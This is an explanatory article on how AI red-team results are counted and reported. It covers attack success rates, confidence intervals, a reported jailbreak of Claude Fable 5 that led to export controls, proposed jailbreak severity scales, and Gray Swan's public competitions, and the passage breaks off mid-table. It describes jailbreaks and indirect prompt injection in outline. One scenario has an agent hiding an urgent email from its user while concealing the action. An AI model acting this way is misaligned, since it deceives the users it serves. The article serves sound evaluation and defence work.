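# Pass/Fail Verdicts, Attack Success Rates and the Statistics of AI Red-Team Reporting

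## What a red-team figure measures

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The term comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged a defending force's plans, as Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming* explains. In AI the target is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The red team tries to make the model do something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as helping with a weapon or handing over a stranger's private data. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the practice broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do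 most of this work. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a policy research center at Georgetown University, objects that people use the term for every kind of AI testing, when red teaming is only one phase of a broader process.

Red teams traditionally described weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward numbers, above all the attack success rate, which researchers and developers now use to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. Each rate estimates some quantity, called the estimand, and two rates that look alike may have different estimands. The paper likens comparing such rates to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison.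 What a red-team result means for safety therefore depends largely on what the testers counted.

### Goals, attempts, breaches and judges

A goal is one harmful request or action that the red team tries to get the system to carry out, such as producing a convincing phishing page. An attempt is one try at one goal, and it yields one response. The testers may send the request as it stands or wrap it in a jailbreak, which is a rewording or addition designed to get past the model's training. The attempt is a breach if the response meets the stated criterion for harm. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether it does.

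The choice of judge can move an attack's measured success rate from near 100% to near zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three openly downloadable models. One attack translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and translated the answers back into English. A keyword rule, which counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a breach, found breaches in 144 of 150 cases. A language model judge, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, found 4. The researchers point out that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. But they also read the 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted these as breaches because they contained no refusal phrase,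 although they gave no help with the request.

Judging is harder when the model is an agent that can read files, send mail or change records. An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence of what it did. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, requires the judge to find evidence that private information reached someone unauthorized. The agent's statement that it disclosed the information is not enough. The benchmark also keeps timeouts and failed deliveries separate from refusals, which affects the denominator. If 20 of 100 attempts crash and 4 of the rest are breaches, the rate is 4% when crashes are counted as resistance and 5% when they are excluded.

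The arithmetic below supposes a judge who never errs, which is more than any real judge can offer.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text with that token added, so an early draw can determine the whole response. For example, the model is likely to refuse if the response happens to open with an apology, but may comply if it opens with "Sure".

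Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and raising it makes that token less likely. Suppose the next token has only two candidates, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1. The compliant opening falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 9% at temperature 2. The effect on whole responses is less simple, and only experiments can settle how temperature changes their breach rate. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, but deployed models are not fully deterministic in practice, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical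 Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's documentation for a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, users must leave it at 1.0 or unset.

For a given goal, p is the probability that a single attempt produces a breach. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against treating p as a property of the model, because it changes with the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and the sampling protocol, even when the model stays the same.

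Repeated attempts can reveal a small p that a single attempt will usually miss. In their main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, without any jailbreak, and none of the three judges found a breach. They then sent each unaltered request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used. This time the language-model judge found at least one breach for half of the requests, and the keyword rule found at least one for all of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so even the lower figure may partly reflect judging errors.

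### Four ways to report a test

Two imaginary models, tested by a red team on the same 100 goals, illustrate the differences. For Model A, the probability of a breach (p) is 1% on each goal. For Model B, it is 20% on 5 of the goals and zero on the other 95.

The simplest report is pass or fail, where the model fails if any attempt ends in a breach. With one try at each goal, Model A passes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Model B can be breached only on its five weak goals, so it passes with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. A team that repeated the test could easily get the opposite verdict on an unchanged model. Three tries at each goal would cut the chance of passing to about 5% for A and 3.5% for B, so a reader can't interpret a pass without knowing how many attempts were made.

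The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals, or of attempts, that end in a breach. When testers try each goal once, the two shares are the same, and the result is usually called ASR@1. Feng and colleagues define ASR@1 as the expected share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds with a single attempt each. Model A has an ASR@1 of 1%. So does Model B, which is breached 20% of the time on 5 goals out of 100 and never on the rest. With more attempts per goal, the two shares differ. Over 100 tries at each of 100 goals, either model will produce about 100 breaches in 10,000 attempts, so the share of attempts stays at about 1%, while the share of goals breached at least once rises. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while the published figures are fractions of goals.

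ASR@k is the share of goals breached at least once within k attempts. Its formula takes two steps. A single attempt fails to produce a breach with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and ASR@k is the average of this quantity over the goals. An attacker who makes up to N tries at a goal and needs only one success is running a best-of-N attack, and the calculation is the same with N in place of k. The two models, equal at one attempt, come out like this:

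| Attempts per goal (k) | ASR@k, Model A | ASR@k, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5% |

A patient attacker can get nearly anything out of Model A. Model B is weak on five goals, and a developer who found those weaknesses could try to fix them. But B isn't necessarily safer, because someone who wants one of those five goals will find B far easier to break than A. If those five are the most dangerous on the list, B's weakness on them is the most important result, and the average doesn't show it.

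The formula holds only if the attempts at a goal are independent and have the same p. Nguyen and colleagues use it to show that a p of 1% becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, but add that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first, and one whose account the provider closes after ten tries can't continue. When goals differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula can give the wrong answer. For Model B, whose average is 1%, it gives an ASR@100 of 63%, when the right answer is 5%. Since p does vary from goal to goal for real models, the formula has to be applied to each goal separately and the results then averaged.

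Adaptive attacks also require a definition of an attempt. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, as one trial. A second trial, by the same definition, must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, also counts a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial, with its own fixed budget. Counting each message separately would make one failed attack look like a hundred successful defenses.

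Testers can estimate ASR@k without knowing p by working out how often a random selection of k of their n attempts at a goal would contain at least one breach. If 2 of 100 attempts were breaches, a random ten would include at least one of them about 19% of the time, so the estimate for ten attempts at that goal is 19%. *Cortex* uses this estimator, which is correct on average for k fresh attempts if the attempts are independent and have the same p.

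The last form of report is the number of attempts until breach, which testers may also express in hours or dollars. For a goal with constant p, the mean m is 1/p, because the tester always makes one attempt and with probability 1 − p must then start again, which gives m = 1 + (1 − p)m. The mean is 100 attempts for any Model A goal and 5 for a weak Model B goal. Model B's other goals are never breached, so they have no mean to report. The number of attempts varies widely between campaigns. Half of all campaigns against a Model A goal succeed by the 69th attempt, while about one in twenty is still without a breach after 298.

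Testing has to stop at some point, so some campaigns end without a breach. Statisticians call such a result censored, because testers know only that a breach would take more effort than they spent. Leaving these results out makes a model look weaker than it is. If testers stop at 100 attempts per goal on Model A, they will breach about 63 of 100 goals, after an average of 42 attempts each. Reporting "42 attempts until breach" would ignore the 37 unbreached goals and understate the true mean by more than half. For Model B, the same practice would give a figure of 5 attempts, based on only 5 of the 100 goals.

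### How far to trust a count

The red team observes only a count of breaches, not the true rate p, and the count could differ if the team ran the test again. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the whole test were repeated many times, the method for a 95% interval would produce ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share of attempts, the underlying model is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of breaches in n independent attempts with the same p. Roughly, the interval contains all the values of p for which the observed count would not be too surprising.

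Say the team tries each of the 100 goals once and sees one breach. The estimate is 1%. The exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the upper end is some two hundred times the lower. Ten breaches in 1,000 independent attempts give the same estimate with a much tighter range, 0.5% to 1.8%. There are approximate methods too. The endpoints in *Cortex* are the two values of p that solve

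(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/N

where p̂ is the observed share, N is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For one breach in 100 this gives 0.2% to 5.4%, close to the exact interval at the top and less so at the bottom.

Kaur's example from the model card (the developer's description of a model) for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, shows why the unit of counting matters. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 in all. On 4 of the prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that counted as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are treated as independent. Users receive responses, though, and readers can't work out from the card what share of the 1,640 was harmful.

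Repeated attempts at the same goal also add less information than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose the testers make all 10,000 attempts, 100 at each goal, and see 100 breaches. An interval calculated as if every attempt were independent runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. That interval is fair for Model A, but all of Model B's breaches come from five goals, and another hundred goals of the same kind might include two weak ones, or nine. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Kaur applies it to families of similar prompts, and it works equally well for repeated attempts at one goal. For Model B, ρ is about 0.19 and the design effect is about 20, so the 10,000 attempts provide as much information about the general breach rate as 500 independent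 ones would.

If n independent attempts produce no breach, p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The probability of seeing no breach is (1 − p)^n, and the limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is about 3% for n = 100 and 1% for n = 300.

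The rule has a long history in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their keyhole operations to use it for series of more than 30 patients. In red teaming, the rule shows how many prompts a test needs before a clean result is good evidence of a low rate. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean result once the test has 299 independent prompts. A rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 prompts, and a rate of one in ten thousand requires about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100.

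A clean run over the 100 goals therefore supports the claim that the average breach rate is below roughly 3%, which is true of both models. Model A and Model B would each achieve such a run about a third of the time. But each goal has been tried only once, and after one refusal, p for that goal could still be as high as 95% at the same level of confidence, so Model B could get a perfect score despite its 20% goals.

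How much a clean result shows also depends on the attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a drug trial records no harms, reviewers ask how thorough its methods for detecting harm were, how many patients took part and for how long. Kaur uses hypothetical success rates to make the same point about red-teaming. If an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it would succeed 85% of the time even against the acceptable model, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. To measure the actual rates, a laboratory would have to run its attack on reference models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report the results of such a test.

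### One breach against many refusals

A single breach refutes the claim that a model never does something, provided the judge was right about it, but no number of refusals can prove the claim. After 100 clean attempts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on p at 3%. After 10,000 the limit is 0.03%, and it never reaches zero. Red teaming can still be worth doing without statistics when the team only wants to show that a failure is possible, because one good example is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof". A breach that occurs once in a million attempts will almost certainly go undetected in every test described here, but ten million attempts by the public would produce about ten of them.

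"Never" is a strict standard, though, and most decisions about a model depend on how often it fails. For those decisions, a single breach can lose its advantage as evidence. Kaur compares two possible breach rates, 1% and 0.5%, using a hypothetical test of 520 prompts. Finding no breaches shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and finding one shifts them the same way by a factor of about 7. Kaur concludes that at this rate a test with no breaches is stronger evidence than a single breach. This is true but easy to misread, because both results favor the lower rate. A 1% rate would produce about five breaches on average, so even one is fewer than expected. For rarer harms, the two results can favor different rates. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no breaches favors the lower rate by a factor of 1.3, while finding one favors the higher rate by a factor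 of 1.5. When one rate is half the other, a test of this size gives opposing results, with the absence of breaches as the stronger evidence, only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

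## One demonstrated jailbreak as a verdict: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, was unavailable to all its users for nearly three weeks because of one reported jailbreak. The red-team finding was what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof, meaning it showed that a failure was possible. The US government acted on it without publishing an estimate of how often the failure occurred.

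### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, because it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests or responses that look dangerous.

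Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report and on June 12, three days after the release, placed both models under export controls. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

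*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, gives an account less favorable to Anthropic. According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. In describing the evidence, Anthropic spoke of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and of "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner".

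The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, with an improved classifier aimed at the reported technique.

Anthropic is the only source for the details of what the model produced, the comparison with weaker models and the performance of the new classifier, and it had an obvious interest in having the incident seem minor. CNAS independently describes the order, the reports from Amazon and the shutdown.

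"Pliny the Liberator", a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, separately and publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says the alleged jailbreak combined disguised text with fictional narratives. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS connects this claim with the export-control order, and it is not evidence about Amazon's technique.

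### Why one breach might be enough

One argument for treating a single breach as a failed test is that people can copy jailbreaks. An expert may need weeks to find one, but the next person only has to paste it in. An average over many attacks would hide this. If 999 techniques fail against a model and one works, the share that works is only 0.1%, but an attacker who has read about the working one will use it.

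The technique also does not have to work every time. Even if p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is only 1%, 459 independent tries give a 99% chance of at least one breach, and a program can send them with little human effort. In cybersecurity, the attacker can often tell which tries worked by running the code. One success may also be enough, because a newly found vulnerability stays useful after the model stops answering.

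This reasoning is most convincing when attackers can retry without consequence and nobody can withdraw or repair the model, as with models that anyone can download. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. If p is 1%, an attacker would make an average of 99 failed requests before the first breach. Anthropic blocks requests as they arrive and later searches for patterns of misuse. It can also block a known technique for every user at once. So p still matters for a hosted model, because a low p gives the provider more chances to catch the attacker before a breach.

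### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's main reply was that Amazon's technique had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from this particular output. But "could", like the jailbreak itself, shows only that something is possible, not how often it happens. A weaker model that finds a flaw in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 100, so it could pass such a test even if Fable 5 found the flaw nearly every time. Anthropic did not publish how many tries each model had, how often each succeeded, or whether the prompts pointed toward the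 flaw. The prompts matter because confirming a vulnerability that Amazon had already located is easier than finding it in a large body of code.

Supporters of the pass/fail verdict can't rely much on this gap, though. If p hardly matters for the jailbreak because an attacker can keep trying, the same is true of the weaker models. To argue that Fable 5 was more dangerous because it succeeded more often, they would have to accept that rates matter and provide one.

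Neither Anthropic nor CNAS gives a success rate for Amazon's technique, or the number of tries behind it. Since users can't lower Fable 5's temperature below 1.0, a prompt that works once may fail the next time. If the researchers succeeded on their only try, the exact 95% interval for the success rate p would run from 2.5% to 100%; if they succeeded once in 200 tries, it would run from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Either result would justify saying that researchers had bypassed the safeguards. The report did cover several vulnerabilities, which suggests more than one success, but the number of failures is missing.

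The verdict also depends on what counts as a breach. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets an answer to a request within the margin has bypassed the classifier but has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous. Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category. Amazon found a breach if the term means that a safeguard let through something it was set to block. If the response has to meet a criterion for harm, the answer depends on what the model wrote.

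Anthropic's own categories complicate that point. After the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5 should and should not block. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, and exploit development as high-risk, and it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block the latter. Amazon's researchers had obtained one exploit demonstration. Such code can be anything from a harmless proof that a flaw exists to a usable weapon. Anthropic calls the behavior routine defensive work but does not describe the code, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgment about which category this example belongs in.

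### A rule that every model would fail

A rule rejecting any model that can be jailbroken would also have kept Fable 5 off the market before Amazon's researchers tested it. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's model card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. That April, the institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours with a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests.

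There are theoretical reasons to expect this of every model. A model learns where to refuse from a finite set of examples, and CNAS argues that no model generalizes from them perfectly, so it will always misjudge some requests. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics. It shows that a successful prompt exists but gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to find one, which varies between models.

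A test that every model fails can't help anyone choose between them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the model later held up in July tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Yet users lost access to Fable 5, while other public models that Anthropic says could produce the same output stayed online.

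Someone who favors the strict rule could accept all this and still argue that no model with a sufficiently dangerous capability should be public. That position is coherent, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 come close to it, but it depends on the model's capability, not on the jailbreak. If every safeguard will eventually fail, a demonstrated jailbreak only confirms what the rule's supporters already assumed, and they should have objected when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The jailbreak is new evidence only if it shows that the safeguards are weaker than people had thought, and judging that requires knowing how much effort it took.

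### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic's account gives only one success rate, and it is for the fix. Anthropic reports that with the new classifier, Fable 5's safeguards block the specific technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases".

The denominator counts only uses of that technique, so it excludes other jailbreaks, including variations an attacker might devise after finding that the original no longer works. Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behavior in the report, so a high score against the same technique shows that the fix works on the problem it was built for. This is a static test, because the attack was not adapted to the new defense, and an attacker who does adapt might do much better.

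Anthropic does not give the number of cases or explain what a case is. Testers would need about 300 independent tries without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 470 with one failure, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases get through. If the cases are repeated tries at one request, a patient attacker will probably get through. If they are different requests, the failures might all come from a few weak ones. Anthropic adds that what gets through may include information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker, so by its account these failures of the filter cause no harm.

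There is also no figure for how often the old classifier blocked the same cases. If Amazon's technique originally worked once in 20 tries, the earlier safeguards were already blocking 95% of attempts, and the improvement is from 95% to 99%. If it worked every time, the improvement is from 0% to 99%. Anthropic does acknowledge that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. A block rate means little without that number, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

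Fable 5's blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The 99% figure measures how often the safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering, but Anthropic published no figure for how often Opus 4.8 then supplies the same output.

Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI tests AI models and is part of the US Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement attributes only the general judgment to CAISI. If Anthropic reports that judgment correctly, CAISI did not treat one bypass as a failing grade, since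 its researchers considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong even though Amazon's researchers had already bypassed them.

### Grading severity

Anthropic's longer-term response was to propose that developers and governments grade jailbreaks by severity. It outlined four criteria on June 30, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and within days published a fuller draft, on which Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

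| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
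| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak at CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would be severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, even though the model would behave the same way, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

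On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would probably also be graded at or near CJS-0, because weaker models could produce everything it produced. The grade therefore depends heavily on the comparison with weaker models, for which Anthropic published no rates. A model that finds a flaw on nearly every try may save an attacker a great deal of work compared with one that finds it once in 50 tries. An assessor who asks only whether the weaker model "could" find the flaw will miss that difference.

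Reliability over repeated tries enters the scale mainly through ease of weaponization. In the June outline, needing many retries explicitly lowers the score, while the July draft refers more generally to effort and skill. Neither explanation of the axis includes a success rate or a fixed number of attempts. The criterion also combines human effort with the number of retries, although retries need not involve any human effort. Fifty tries take a lot of work if a person must rewrite the prompt each time, but almost none if a script resends the same prompt.

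Reliability also affects the score for capability gain. If only some of a technique's many outputs work, Anthropic would lower the score, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the good ones. This adjustment is sensible where checking is hard, but it underrates the threat where the attacker can test each output automatically. The draft does let assessors raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable". Anthropic therefore accepts the main argument for a pass/fail verdict for outputs of that kind.

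CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, while the model was still offline. Universality is the range of requests on which a jailbreak works. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion to how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. None of these is a success rate, but depth depends on reliability because a long task offers many opportunities for refusal. If a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working at each step, and one refusal ends the task, it will get through 20 independent steps only about 12% of the time.

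The scale is part of a larger plan in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet model providers every month and track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, and the government would match its response to the severity. CNAS's possible measures range from patching the one technique to restricting access by verified identity to cutting off public access. In June the government had gone almost directly to cutting off public access, in effect though not in wording, because Anthropic could not verify who its users were.

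The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, followed in the autumn with a proposal to rate jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes. Reliability is not a separate criterion, though retries could count under ease of deployment, as they do in Anthropic's outline. An older scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives weight to how many models and vendors a tactic affects and how easily an attacker can redirect it to new purposes. It treats a tactic that works on ten models as more severe than one that "reliably breaks a single model".

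The Forum's system and Anthropic's both borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that CVSS has proved a poor guide to which flaws need fixing first, because it rates how bad a flaw could be without considering whether anyone is exploiting it. Security teams now supplement it with other measures, including an estimate of the probability that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days. That probability differs from p, which assumes that somebody has already decided to attack. But a similar addition would suit jailbreaks, since reports could give a measured success rate alongside the severity grade instead of folding it into one of the grade's axes.

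Somebody would have to measure it, and the developer is an awkward choice. Resilient Cyber doubts that a scale will be credible if the companies whose models it rates also maintain it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the major developers before release, and reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Under the CNAS plan, the government's process would include reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variants of it and testing it on other companies' models. CNAS does not ask the testers to record how many tries each model took, but they would already be running the attacks, and the count would provide the success rate and the baseline that were missing in June.

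## Counting breaches in public competitions: Gray Swan's arenas and hazard tracker

Public red-teaming competitions record failed attempts as well as breaches, so they can supply what was missing from the Fable 5 case. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run 19 of them since September 2024 and has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who attack anonymized models. Even with full records, the result depends on which denominator is used.

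*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives two figures for a month-long contest: a 100% success rate against every agent and one violation in 25 chats. They can both be true, since the first is the share of agents breached at least once and the second is the rate of violations per chat. But the talk's rounded totals, 60,000 violations in more than 2 million chats, come to about one in 33. For what appears to be the same contest, Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaches in 1.8 million attempts, or one in 29.

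### Attacks hidden in what an agent reads

A later competition tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with government institutes and AI developers. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. They wrote the hidden text, and the agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could use its tools several times.

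In most scenarios, a breach had to meet two conditions. The agent had to carry out the harmful action, which a program checked, and its final reply had to hide this from the user. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be above 7. (Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.)

Requiring concealment lowers the rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published breach rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A company that wants to know how often an agent can be made to do damage, whether or not the user notices, needs the higher figures.

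Overall, participants made 271,588 attempts and achieved 8,648 breaches, a rate of 3.2%. They could read each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the breach rate among submissions was 12.8%. The 3.2% rate, which Dziemian and colleagues use, measures how often an attack worked, while the 12.8% rate measures how often judges accepted an attack that a participant thought worth submitting. The 3.2% rate counts some 204,000 unsubmitted attempts as failures although no judge examined them, so it will be slightly too low if participants overlooked any breaches.

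The gap between the best and worst models also changes with the count:

| What the count measures | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone breached the model | Yes | Yes |
| Share of 37 goals breached at least once | 35% | 100% |
| Share of attempts that were breaches | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of previously successful attacks that worked when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

Participants breached all 13 models in the competition, so a pass/fail test can't distinguish them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports this result but adds that the models "differed sharply" in how many attacks succeeded. Gemini's breach rate per attempt was 17 times Opus's, but its share of goals breached was less than three times Opus's. That share can't exceed 100%, which Gemini reached. It also depends on the number of attempts, and Gemini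 received about 19,600 to Opus's 12,000.

The last row has another denominator. After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Gemini, which had been the weakest model by a wide margin, now did better than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, which had attack success rates of 53% and 51%. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the researchers had already removed the attacks that never worked on any model.

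A recorded breach also depends partly on chance. During the competition, the researchers judged each attack only once per model. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although for the Claude and GPT families at least half worked again. Likewise, some attacks that failed in the competition would have succeeded on another try.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since real attackers would know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. Their point about information is reasonable, but the rates are averages over 464 people of very different ability, and an expert with the same information could succeed more often. The organizers also asked developers to turn off their external filters, so the results describe the models without the safeguards a customer might have.

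The 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show what share of ordinary emails would cause harm. If one email in 10,000 carried such an attack, a 0.5% breach rate would mean one breach in two million emails. The share of emails that cause harm depends as much on how common attacks are as on the breach rate, and a competition can measure only the breach rate.

### The Hazard Hunt

Gray Swan held a much larger contest, the Hazard Hunt, from November 16 to 27, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety results, gives the totals. The 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaches. An attempt here is one user message, and the same totals answer several questions:

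| Question | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone in a large crowd breach the model? | Models breached at least once | All 24 with a published rate |
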